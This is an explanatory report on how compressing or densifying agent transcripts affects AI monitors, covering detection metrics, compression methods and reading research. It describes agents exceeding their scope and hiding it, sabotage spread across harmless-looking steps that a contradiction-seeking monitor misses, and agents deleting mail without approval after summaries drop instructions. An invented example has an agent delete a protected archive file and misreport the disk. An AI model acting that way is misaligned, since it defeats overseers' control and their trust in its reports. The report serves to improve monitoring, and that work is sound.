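# How dense and complex context affects an AI monitor's ability to catch inconsistencies

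## What a model monitor does and how its performance is scored

A model monitor is a language model that reads the record of another AI system's work and gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a suspicion score. Companies run monitors because AI agents (language models that issue commands, browse the web and edit files on their own) produce far more text than people can check. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it functions as intended.

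AI monitors can have a large volume of text to review. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 hack by a swarm of agents. The agents left about 1,300 records, often millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. Routine monitoring inside a company works in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer (the clearest example of a monitor), an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

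Reading the record is worth the money because it usually contains the evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of real cases from 2026, includes 25 in which an agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope and took some step to hide this. In the catalogued cases, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Detection then depends on how well the monitor reads the record, and an operator who shortens the record to save money changes what the monitor has to read.

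### Tokens, the context window and a transcript

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and it has to hold both the monitor's instructions and the material under review. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models as monitors and chose open-source models with a window of at least 32,768 tokens so that long agent records would fit. A record of several million tokens can exceed much larger windows, and the operator then has to split or compress it.

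The record is called a transcript. It contains the instructions, the agent's reasoning where the system shows it, the agent's actions, and their results. Here is a short invented example.

1. The operator instructs the agent to free up space on a file server, and to delete nothing in the folder /archive without approval from the records office.
2. The agent checks the disk. The result: 94% full.
3. The agent clears the temporary files.
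4. The agent searches for large files. The result is a list of 212 names with their folders, and on line 140 stands /archive/finance/ledger_2019.db.
5. The agent notes that nobody has opened ledger_2019.db for four years.
6. The agent deletes ledger_2019.db.
7. The agent reports that the disk, 80% full at the start, is now 71% full.

Step 6 breaks the instruction in step 1, but it doesn't look wrong by itself because the deletion mentions only a file name. To catch the violation, a monitor has to connect the deletion with the line in step 4 that puts the file in the archive and with the instruction in step 1. In a real transcript, thousands of lines may separate them. If the operator cuts the transcript between steps 4 and 5, a monitor that reads only the second piece cannot find the violation.

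### Contradictions, broken instructions and sabotage

An inconsistency is a pair of passages that cannot both be right, and the invented transcript contains two. One is a contradiction between statements. According to step 2 the disk was 94% full, but according to step 7 it had been 80% full. Contradictory statements can be in neighbouring sentences or at opposite ends of a transcript, so only some require the monitor to compare distant passages.

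The deletion breaks an instruction. Operators usually give their rules at the start, so the distance between a rule and its breach tends to grow as the job gets longer. A designer can shorten that distance by copying the rules into the monitor's prompt, although in the example the monitor would still need line 140 of the search result. A monitor can catch other breaches without comparing parts of the transcript. The misbehaviour that Yang and colleagues collected includes violations of safety rules and permissions, such as helping with a harmful request, and these are typically explicit in the response itself.

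Sabotage whose steps each look harmless is harder to catch. In its 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the risk as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes, so the damage need not be visible at the step that causes it. Suppose an agent shortens the storage time for backups from 90 days to 7 to save space. Forty steps later, it switches off a noisy alert about failed backups. Much later, it removes some old originals that the backups supposedly cover. Each step has a decent reason, and no two contradict each other. A monitor that searches only for contradictory pairs will find nothing, because the harm comes from all three steps together. To catch this kind of sabotage, a monitor always has to combine separate passages, often distant ones.

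The number of possible combinations of statements grows much faster than the transcript. A transcript with 100 statements contains 4,950 possible pairs, while one with 1,000 statements contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A language model must somehow pick out the few combinations that matter, although it does not go through them one at a time.

### Hit rate and false alarm rate

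To score a monitor, a tester needs transcripts whose status is known, some bad and some clean. Yang and colleagues built 1,505 pairs, each with a misbehaving and a benign response to the same request. They gave the monitor the request and one response, and asked whether the response showed misbehaviour. In one version the monitor returned only a binary judgment; in the other it also had to quote its evidence when it found misbehaviour. Two rates summarise the results:

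$$H = \frac{\text{bad transcripts flagged}}{\text{all bad transcripts}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{clean transcripts flagged}}{\text{all clean transcripts}}$$

*H* is the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues report the miss rate, which is 1 − *H*.

The two rates have to be read together, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Averaging the two kinds of success into one accuracy figure can hide opposite errors, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows with a test of when language models should call a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies (the mean of the success rates on examples that need the tool and examples that don't) of 0.65 and 0.64. Yet gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even where it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. The models tell the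 two kinds of example apart about equally well, but gemma-2-9b needs to call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates those two aspects of performance. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as hearing a faint tone, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas. The theory assumes that each transcript gives the monitor some amount of evidence of wrongdoing, *x*. This amount is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 0 for clean transcripts and a higher mean, *d′*, for bad ones. The monitor flags a transcript when *x* exceeds a threshold *k*.

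Write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and *z* for its inverse, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The share of clean transcripts above the threshold is Φ(−*k*), and the share of bad ones is Φ(*d′* − *k*). Hence *z*(*F*) = −*k* and *z*(*H*) = *d′* − *k*, and subtraction removes the threshold:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

This is sensitivity, the distance between bad and clean transcripts as the monitor perceives them. At *d′* = 0 it cannot tell them apart. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two distributions:

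$$c = k - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A negative *c* means a monitor that is ready to flag, a positive one a monitor that demands more evidence.

Two further measures are common. Informedness, also known as Youden's *J*, is simply

$$J = H - F$$

with 0 for chance and 1 for perfection. The other measure needs a suspicion score in place of a bare verdict. By sliding the threshold from strict to lenient and plotting *H* against *F* at every setting, a tester draws the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one: 0.5 at chance, 1 at best. Under the theory's assumptions the difference between two such scores has mean *d′* and standard deviation √2, which gives

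$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

### Two monitors compared

Suppose that monitor A flags 90% of bad transcripts and 10% of clean ones, and that monitor B flags 98% and 50%.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate *H* | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| False alarm rate *F* | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| *z*(*H*) | 1.28 | 2.05 |
| *z*(*F*) | −1.28 | 0.00 |
| *d′* | 2.56 | 2.05 |
| *c* | 0.00 | −1.03 |
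| *J* | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| AUC (from *d′*) | 0.965 | 0.927 |

B catches more inconsistencies than A but is worse at distinguishing transcripts that contain them from clean ones. Its hit rate is high because its threshold for flagging is low. If A's threshold were lowered to match B's hit rate of 0.98, A would raise false alarms on about 31% of clean transcripts, compared with 50% for B.

*J* overstates the difference in ability. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate does not separate sensitivity from bias. In the example, if B moved its threshold to the midpoint, its *J* would rise from 0.48 to about 0.70 with no improvement in discrimination. So roughly two thirds of the gap in *J* between the monitors comes from where B sets its threshold.

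B's line may still be the right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the threshold that maximises expected value. Put in terms of transcripts, it is

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{clean})}{P(\text{bad})} \cdot \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_H + C_M}$$

Here *β* is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, so the monitor flags a transcript when the evidence is at least *β* times as probable under "bad" as under "clean". *V* is the value of a correct clearance or a hit, and *C* is the cost of a false alarm or a miss. A's threshold corresponds to *β* = 1 and B's to *β* ≈ 0.12. If one transcript in a hundred is bad and only the costs count, A's setting is optimal when a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, and B's is optimal when a miss costs about 800 times as much. A ratio of 800 could be reasonable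 where a miss might lead to a catastrophe, but someone has to handle the extra flags. In 10,000 transcripts with 100 bad ones, B catches eight more bad transcripts than A and raises 3,960 more false alarms.

### Where the formulas can mislead

Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite *z*. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flagged transcripts and 1 to the total, in both the bad and the clean set. A monitor that catches 20 out of 20 then gets a corrected hit rate of 0.976 and a *z* of 1.98, while one that catches 200 out of 200 gets 0.998 and 2.81. At the same false-alarm rate, their *d′* values differ by 0.83, so *d′* for a near-perfect monitor partly reflects the number of transcripts in the test.

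The assumption of equal spread is a more serious problem. Plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) at several thresholds tests it, because equal spreads give a line with slope 1. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small language models answer factual questions and used the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, and mostly between about 0.5 and 0.65 for the models tuned to follow instructions.

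A slope like that would change the conclusion about A and B. The line through their two points in the table has a slope of (2.05 − 1.28) / (0 + 1.28), or 0.60. If monitors behave like Cacioli's question-answerers, A and B could be the same monitor at two thresholds, with an AUC of about 0.96 at both, and the apparent loss of sensitivity would be an artefact of the formula. Slopes measured on trivia questions may not apply to monitoring and would need to be checked. But a single pair of rates cannot show whether sensitivity has changed, so a tester who suspects a change does better to collect suspicion scores and draw the whole curve. The criterion still needs to be reported with the AUC, because the AUC does not show where on the curve a monitor operates.

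### What dense text could change

Compression makes a transcript denser, with more information in each token. This could make bad transcripts harder to distinguish from clean ones, which lowers *d′*, or change how much evidence the monitor requires before flagging a transcript, which moves *c*, or both. The hit rate alone does not show which has happened. If monitor A's hit rate drops from 0.90 to 0.85 on dense text while its false alarm rate rises to 0.15, *d′* has fallen to 2.07 and the monitor discriminates worse. If its false alarm rate instead falls to 0.06, *d′* stays about the same and the monitor only requires more evidence before flagging a transcript.

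When a monitor misses more inconsistencies, the remedy depends on whether its response bias has changed or its sensitivity has declined. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and remedies for that would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity. A new threshold can correct a change in a monitor's response bias, but lost sensitivity requires a better model or a more readable transcript.

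Criterion and sensitivity can change independently in language models. Dong and colleagues trained four models on the outputs of copies whose internal activations they had altered, which shifted the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in models that reviewed another model's recommendations. As the accompanying account of the work grew more detailed, hit rates stayed between 99% and 100%, false alarms rose from 39% to 60%, *d′* rose from 2.42 to 2.68 and *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58. A modest loss of sensitivity would be hard to detect with hit rates so close to 100%, and the more detailed accounts were also longer, so the experiment does not establish the effect of density itself.

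## What compression does to the information in a text

An operator can shorten a transcript by deleting tokens, having a language model rewrite it in a terser notation, or replacing it with a summary. All three methods tend to make the text denser, but they lose different information. Researchers have tested them on models that answer questions or carry out tasks, not on monitors, so their effects on monitors are inferred here.

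### Deleting predictable tokens

The early methods deleted whatever a language model could have guessed. Information theory measures how hard a token is to guess by its self-information, also called surprisal, which psychologists use to predict how long people spend reading a word:

$$I(x_t) = -\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

*P* is the probability a language model assigns to the token, given all the text before it. A token with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 carries 10 bits. The information in a phrase is the sum of the information in its tokens.

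*Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduces Selective Context, a method based on this formula. A small language model computes the self-information of every token. The method then joins tokens into noun phrases, adds up the values in each phrase, and removes every phrase below a chosen percentile. In one example, it removed half the phrases and kept 57.2% of the tokens. A sentence about how ideal continual learning (CL) models "in the real world" should deal with domain shifts became "Ideal CL models in should deal domain shifts". A reader can still recover the topic and the claim, but not the real-world setting.

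LLMLingua, also from 2023, refined the idea. A budget controller limits how much the method may cut, and the method then deletes tokens in rounds to account for how they depend on each other (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*). Its successor, LLMLingua-2, replaces the probability formula with a small classifier, trained on examples from GPT-4, that reads the text in both directions and selects which tokens to keep.

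Compression can delete tokens that look dispensable but determine the answer. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) ran the compression method LLMLingua-2 on a school arithmetic problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. The compressed version kept the muffins but lost "with four". The right answer is $18, but a reader of the compressed problem would calculate $26 and have no sign that anything was missing. The same method deleted the option letters from multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on one set of science questions fell to 6–7%.

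### The arithmetic of deletion

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 tokens that average 3 bits each, or 3,000 bits in total. (Three bits is realistic. When Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) scored ten long passages with DeepSeek V4 Pro for *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, the result came to about 2.9 bits per token.) An operator deletes 400 tokens that average 1 bit:

$$\frac{1000 \times 3 - 400 \times 1}{600} = \frac{2600}{600} \approx 4.3 \text{ bits per token}$$

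The transcript is now 40% shorter but has lost only 13% of its information, so the average token carries 44% more than before. A monitor therefore has to take in nearly as much information from fewer tokens.

The calculation gives each surviving token the probability it had in the original text, but deleting its neighbours changes that probability. In the sentence "Nobody has opened it for four years", a number is fairly likely after "for". Without "for", "four" directly follows "opened it", where a number is much less likely. If its probability drops from 1/16 to 1/256, its self-information doubles from 4 bits to 8, although the sentence contains no new fact. The 4.3 bits are therefore only a first estimate of the figure a model would give for the compressed text, and the broken grammar will often make the real figure higher.

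### Telegraphic rewriting

A language model that rewrites a text can keep the relations between words while dropping the words that expressed them. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Telegraph English*, set out a notation with about 40 symbols and one fact per line. An arrow means causation, for instance, and "VS" marks a contrast. In their showcase example, a 68-token sentence about machine learning in medical diagnostics shrinks to 14 tokens:

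ML→MEDICAL-DIAGNOSTICS: EARLY-DETECTION+27.5% ∧ FALSE-POSITIVE-12% [JOHNSON:2023]

The notation's first principle allows dropping only what a reader could infer from the rest. In the original, false positives fell by "approximately 12%" compared with traditional methods, but the compressed version still omits both "approximately" and the comparison.

The question-answering results have the same pattern. On 4,081 questions about main facts, GPT-4.1 answered 99.1% correctly from the rewritten text, compared with 100% from the original. On 801 questions about fine details, rewriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 99.6% to 96.5%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's from 93.8% to 84.3%. One rewrite turned a deadline of 30 calendar days into "30D", which no longer distinguishes calendar days from business days. Deleting tokens with LLMLingua-2 gave somewhat lower accuracy on the same details (93.3% for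 GPT-4o and 82.0% for GPT-4o-mini), but rewriting had an advantage in this comparison because it removed only 41.5% of the tokens on average, while LLMLingua-2 removed about 50%.

Compression can remove little from a text that is already dense. The rewritten passages ranged from 13% to 157% of their original length, and those that grew had been short and dense.

Zhu and colleagues went further and told models to compress text without regard for human readability, mixing languages, symbols and emojis. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the compressed version. On one set of 214 questions, a DeepSeek model scored 94% with the original documents, 90% with versions compressed by GPT-5.4 and 70% with versions compressed by Kimi. So strong models can read very dense text,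 but a monitor may do much worse with another model's shorthand than with plain prose.

### Summarising an agent's history

Long-running agents summarise their own history, a step called compaction. When the conversation nears a set number of tokens, the software prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the conversation and starts again from the summary. The model selects what goes into the summary, and it mostly keeps what it needs to continue the task.

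Compression damages rules more than other information. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying of the reference program, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The loss builds up because each summary draws on the previous one, and nothing restores a missing rule. Part of the increase may reflect the mix of models, since those that summarize most often have more weight among the later summaries. The models also differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51.

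In 44 real coding sessions, the same researchers found that summaries lost 6.2% of the users' feature requirements, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature by rereading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Task scores don't reveal this loss, because they hardly changed with the compaction threshold for the two models with context windows of about a million tokens.

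Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether agents still follow a standing instruction after their history is compacted. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted mail without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Across a wider set of tests, the compression methods kept 17% of such instructions on average, and LLMLingua-2 kept none. In one set of agent records, summaries kept about 90% of the instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as the history grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length throughout, so up to ten times as much material had to fit in the same space. Storing the instructions in a separate list and attaching it to the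 summary raised retention above 90%.

Summaries can also add information that was not in the original text. *Prune the Summary, Not the History (2026)* examines 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. Most of the prompts instruct the model to include decisions and next steps. The model then invents a plan, and after compaction the agent cannot distinguish that plan from a fact it observed.

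A missing rule is worse for a monitor than a vague one. In the file-server example, suppose a summary keeps the deletion of ledger_2019.db but omits the order to leave /archive alone. No monitor can find the inconsistency in that summary, because only one side of it is there. An operator can avoid this by saving the full record and giving it to the monitor instead of the agent's summary, but then the monitor has to read all of it.

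### Information load, density and length

Information load is the total amount a reader has to process, counted in distinct facts or in bits. It follows directly from the definition of density that

$$\text{load} = \text{density} \times \text{length}$$

There are thus two ways to double the density of a text, and they test different things.

| | Facts | Tokens | Facts per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
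| Original text | 40 | 1,000 | 40 |
| More facts at the same length | 80 | 1,000 | 80 |
| The same facts in fewer tokens | 40 | 500 | 80 |

Some recall experiments pack more facts into a context of fixed length. If a model does worse in these experiments, the cause could be the higher density or the larger number of facts. Only the last row of the table describes compression, which puts the same facts in a shorter text. If a model does worse on the compressed text than on the original, the number of facts cannot be the reason. If it does equally well, the higher density may still have hurt its performance while the shorter length helped by a similar amount.

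None of the three quantities can change alone, because any two of them fix the third. But they lead to different predictions about compression that loses no facts. If a monitor's errors depend only on the number of facts, this compression should make no difference. If they depend on length, it should help, and if they depend on density, it should hurt. Real compression usually loses some facts as well, as in the deletion example, where the load fell by 13%. A monitor's misses may then come from the missing facts rather than the density of the remaining text.

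### Ways to measure density

Researchers have several ways to put a number on density, and compression can distort all of them.

The density of a text can be measured in propositions per word, where a proposition is a single claim. "The agent then went ahead and deleted the ledger, which nobody had opened for four years" has 16 words and makes three claims, which are that the agent deleted the ledger, that nobody had opened it, and that this had lasted four years. "Agent deleted ledger, unopened four years" makes the same claims in six words, so the density rises from 0.19 to 0.50. Counting claims by hand is slow, so a simple program might instead count verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions, conjunctions and numbers. It would count eight in the long version and three in the short one, or 0.50 per word in both, and so would show no change in density.

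The number of **distinct entities per 100 tokens** is easy to compute, because names of files, people and places are easy to count. But it is very high for a simple list of 212 file names, and may be zero for a dense paragraph of conditions and exceptions. A program may also count ledger_2019.db and /archive/finance/ledger_2019.db as two entities, when catching the violation in the file-server example depends on recognising that they are the same file.

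**Mean surprisal** is the average self-information per token. It rises with anything unexpected, useful or not. A file's SHA-256 fingerprint, a string of 64 random-looking characters, carries up to 256 bits but doesn't help a monitor tell whether the agent broke a rule. Mean surprisal also depends on the model used to measure it. The perplexities that Zhu and colleagues report for the same ten original passages convert to 2.8 bits per token with one model and 3.9 with another, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an ordinary summary scored 3.0 bits, almost the same as the original's 2.9, while the symbol-heavy rewrite scored 6.8. Some of that increase comes from greater density and some from odd spelling and grammar, and the average cannot separate them. Li and colleagues noticed that models also give lower values to later text, so they scored each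 sentence on its own.

The usual measure of vocabulary variety divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Longer texts repeat more words, so the ratio falls with length even when the style stays the same. A compressed text will therefore score higher partly because it is short, which makes the ratio a poor way to compare it with the original. Calling one file "the ledger", "the database" and "the document" also raises the score without adding information.

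The **file-compression ratio** measures how much a program such as gzip shrinks a text. Repetitive text shrinks a great deal and dense text much less. But the program detects only repeated strings of characters, so it processes "The disk was 94% full" and "The disk was 80% full" almost identically, even though the two differing digits make them contradictory. Random strings also shrink little, so the ratio makes them appear dense, and on short texts the program's fixed overhead distorts the ratio.

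When testing monitors, it is safest to write the transcripts from a known list of facts and report both the number of facts and the number of tokens. Mean surprisal is a useful second measure if the same model scores every version.

### The CAVEWOMAN experiment

Cutting words from a prompt to save money is popular enough to have a name, "caveman style". Adeyemi and colleagues tested it on eight models and five sets of questions, covering school mathematics, yes-or-no questions about a passage, elementary science, common sense, and university science. A program removed words from each question according to their part of speech, at five levels of severity. The scores of the two OpenAI models on the mathematics problems give the clearest picture:

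| Level | What remains of the question | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| 1 | No articles, prepositions, conjunctions, modal verbs or similar words | 74.4% | 82.8% |
| 2 | Nouns, verbs and numbers | 22.1% | 41.5% |
| 3 | Nouns and numbers | 5.8% | 18.9% |
| 4 | The first 15 words of level 3 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Removing only the small grammatical words, which connect the other words, lowered GPT-4o's score by 15 points and GPT-5.4's by eight. At level 1, for example, the duck problem still has the number four but not the "with" that linked it to the muffins.

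The deeper levels are harder to interpret because the limit on answer length shrank along with the question, from 400 tokens at level 0 to 20 at level 4. Few models can work through an arithmetic problem in 20 tokens. Some of the other results are unreliable even at level 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.4% on the complete mathematics problems in this part of the experiment and 95.1% in another part that used the same problems with a different system prompt. This gap is weak evidence about the model's arithmetic, because the scoring program often failed to extract an answer from the response and counted each failure as an error.

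Shortening the questions also raised the cost for three of the four commercial models. At level 1, the models read about 15 fewer tokens per question, but three of them wrote 10 to 18 more in reply, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. The cost per question changed by −2.6% for GPT-4o, +3.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, +5.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and +15.4% for GPT-5.4. The largest increase on a single dataset was 80%.

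The cost result probably does not apply to monitoring. The study's questions averaged between 33 and 117 tokens, so compressing them could save little. A monitor reads a very long text and writes a short verdict. At the study's prices for GPT-5.4, cutting a 100,000-token transcript by 40% would save five cents, enough to pay for 5,000 extra output tokens.

Accuracy may carry over better, but the experiment did not isolate density. The filter removed information along with words, so the models had fewer facts to work with rather than the same facts in less space. That would explain why the models in the *Telegraph English* tests lost much less accuracy even though the text was shortened more. In those tests, a model chose what to cut and replaced the lost connections with symbols.

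Adeyemi and colleagues also left the questions whole and told the models to answer tersely. This cut costs by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three of the four commercial models, and their accuracy mostly held up at level 1. However, among the six models that do not normally reason at length or answer tersely, 51.9% of all answers were correct but no longer matched the content of the model's own full-length answer. Part of this is unavoidable, since a bare "yes" cannot imply the argument behind it. A monitor still loses information, because an agent that writes tersely leaves less of its reasoning in the transcript, and later processing cannot restore the missing reasoning.

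### When shorter texts help

Compression can also improve performance. Zhang and colleagues compared six methods on 13 datasets with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, usually removing about half of the text. On short mathematics problems, every method lowered accuracy, and even the best reduced it from 33.7% to 29.7%. On long documents, most methods improved performance. The best of them, LongLLMLingua, raised the score for questions about several documents from 0.095 to 0.334, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer.

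Choosing the right words explains only part of the improvement. Text with words deleted at random also beat the original by small margins in three of the four groups of long tasks, so the shorter length itself seems to have helped. LongLLMLingua had a further advantage because it uses the question to select what to delete. All three models are also now old, and their low scores on the full documents left plenty of room for improvement.

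In answers about long documents, compression also raised the share of hallucinated statements from 8% to between 12% and 21%, depending on the method. Yet three of the six methods reduced the share of answers containing any hallucination, so their errors were concentrated in fewer answers. The researchers attribute most of the hallucinations to lost information, which the models replaced with guesses. A monitor that fills gaps in this way could see a contradiction where the full transcript has none.

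Some designers of AI agents conclude that they should make context as dense as possible, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs, get distracted by irrelevant text, and make good use of much less context than their windows nominally hold. On this view, a context should contain everything the next decision requires and as little else as possible, and natural phrasing matters less as long as the model can still read the text.

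Density here means *relevant* information per token, not total information per token. Deleting a thousand lines of routine output raises the share of relevant text without making the remaining lines harder to read. An agent can usually judge what is relevant to its next task, but a monitor's operator often can't judge what is relevant to the monitor, because the evidence may be in a line that looked routine at the time of compression. In the file-server example, the evidence was on line 140 of a search result, and almost any sensible compressor would have removed that line.

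## Why dense and complex text is hard for human readers

Text compressed without losing any facts still takes effort to read. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how dense text affects readers, mostly by timing their reading and testing what they remember afterwards.

### Propositions and reading time

The practice of measuring density in propositions, or single claims, per word comes from this research. Harrag, Sabil and colleagues (2024), in *Propositional density*, break the sentence "The old gray mare has a very large nose" into five:

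1. The mare has a nose.
2. She is old.
3. She is gray.
4. Her nose is large.
5. It is not just large but very large.

Five propositions in nine words give a density of 0.56 propositions per word. Sentences of the same length can differ a good deal in density. Harrag and colleagues compare two 16-word sentences about a farmer. The first, in which he grows wheat and wears a blue hat, has six propositions. The second has nine, because the farmer is weary, battles drought, plants wheat, seeks help and prays for rain.

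In a 1973 experiment, Walter Kintsch and Janice Keenan used sentences with nearly the same number of words but between four and nine propositions. One sentence, about Romulus taking the Sabine women by force, has four propositions. Another of similar length, which blames Cleopatra's downfall on her foolish trust in fickle Roman politicians, has eight. People read each sentence at their own pace and then wrote down what they remembered. They spent about 1.5 seconds more on reading for each additional proposition they recalled. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) cites the experiment as evidence that the number of propositions, rather than the number of words, determines reading time. A weakness of the design is that the sentences differ in more than density. The Cleopatra sentence is also more abstract than the Romulus sentence and makes a causal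 claim.

Reading more slowly does not fully make up for the density of a text. According to Harrag and colleagues, people take longer to read a text and recall less of it when it contains more propositions in the same number of words. They describe a comparison in which older adults spent more time on the denser sentences than younger adults did. The difference was related to how much information people could hold in working memory, which keeps it available during a task.

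Counting propositions takes some judgment. Kintsch and van Dijk report that people with some practice in their system produce essentially identical lists. But when three experts analysed the sentence "Lyle pushed Paris out of his mind for three months", their counts were three, five and seven.

Reading speed can also be a misleading measure of comprehension. In *A fan effect in anaphor processing*, people read a sentence that listed either two or five nouns, read a second sentence that referred back to one of them, and then responded to a test word. With five nouns, they read the second sentence faster but responded to the test word more slowly and less accurately. The researchers suggest that people hurried to reach the test before they forgot the list. Kintsch and van Dijk want comprehension measured by reading time and test performance together.

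### A buffer of four propositions

Kintsch and van Dijk's model gives a reason why density should strain memory. Readers cannot compare every proposition with every other, so in the model they process a text in cycles, usually a sentence at a time. At the end of each cycle, the reader keeps a few propositions in a short-term buffer and drops the rest. If the next sentence mentions a person, thing or fact that is still in the buffer, reading continues almost without effort. Otherwise, the reader must search memory or reread the text and, if that fails, infer the missing link. These searches and inferences take the most effort, and the model predicts a text's difficulty from how many of them it requires.

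The worked example is a paragraph about students who belonged to the Black Panther Party and complained of police harassment. Its five sentences contain 46 propositions, and the simulated buffer holds only four propositions at a time. The first four sentences connect without trouble. The fifth introduces a study of whether the students' charges were true, but by then the buffer no longer contains the complaint, so the reader has to search for it.

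The buffer also affects what a reader remembers. Each time a proposition takes part in a cycle, it has a probability *p* of being available for recall later. After *k* cycles the probability is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a reader has, for example, a 30% chance of remembering a proposition each time they process it, keeping it in mind for three cycles raises that chance to 66%. Kintsch and van Dijk suggest that good readers keep propositions that are recent or connect to many others. This would explain why people recall the main points of a text two or three times as often as the details.

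Denser sentences contain more propositions. If each sentence adds *n* propositions and the buffer carries over *s*, every cycle after the first handles *n* + *s*, so the average proposition takes part in about 1 + *s*/*n* cycles. With a buffer of four, that is 1.67 cycles at six propositions per sentence and 1.33 at twelve. Each proposition in a denser sentence therefore gets less rehearsal, and a larger share are processed in only one cycle.

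In this model, the reader searches only when a new sentence fails to connect, which is part of why people miss contradictions, including those in transcripts. In the file-server example from earlier, the deletion of ledger_2019.db connects with the preceding step because both mention the same file. A reader who works as the model describes therefore has no reason to go back to the rule about /archive.

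### Surprisal and the time spent on each word

A second line of research times people word by word, often by tracking their eyes. John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 proposed that the effort a word takes depends on its surprisal, the same quantity that early compression methods used to decide which tokens to delete. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) points out that the theory needs a further assumption before anyone can test it, namely a rule that turns surprisal into reading time. The simplest rule is a straight line:

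$$\text{RT}(w_t) = a + b \cdot s(w_t) + \text{terms for word length and frequency}$$

Here *s* is the surprisal of the word, *b* is the extra time per bit and *a* is the time that any word takes. Nobody can observe the probabilities in a reader's head, so researchers take them from a language model.

To test whether reading time rises linearly with surprisal, researchers fit two statistical models to the same data, one limited to a straight line and one that allows a curve. If the curved model predicts no better, they keep the line. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) applied this method to gaze duration, the time the eyes rest on a word when they first reach it, and found a linear relation. Some researchers have argued instead that effort rises faster than surprisal, and others that it rises more slowly. The shape may also depend on which language model supplies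 the probabilities. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) included conditions closer to an auditor's work, in which people read to answer a question or read a text for the second time, and found a linear relation there too.

The effect is small, with estimates of *b* typically a few milliseconds per bit. At 4 milliseconds per bit, a proposition would have to carry 375 bits to explain the 1.5 seconds that Kintsch and Keenan measured, far more than a handful of words contains. The two kinds of experiment seem to measure different work. Eye-tracking mostly records the effort of recognising each word and fitting it into the sentence, while Kintsch and Keenan's readers also had to store the content for a memory test. Someone who checks a transcript for inconsistencies also has to store the content, so reading times from ordinary prose probably understate how much work density adds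 for that person.

### Uniform information density

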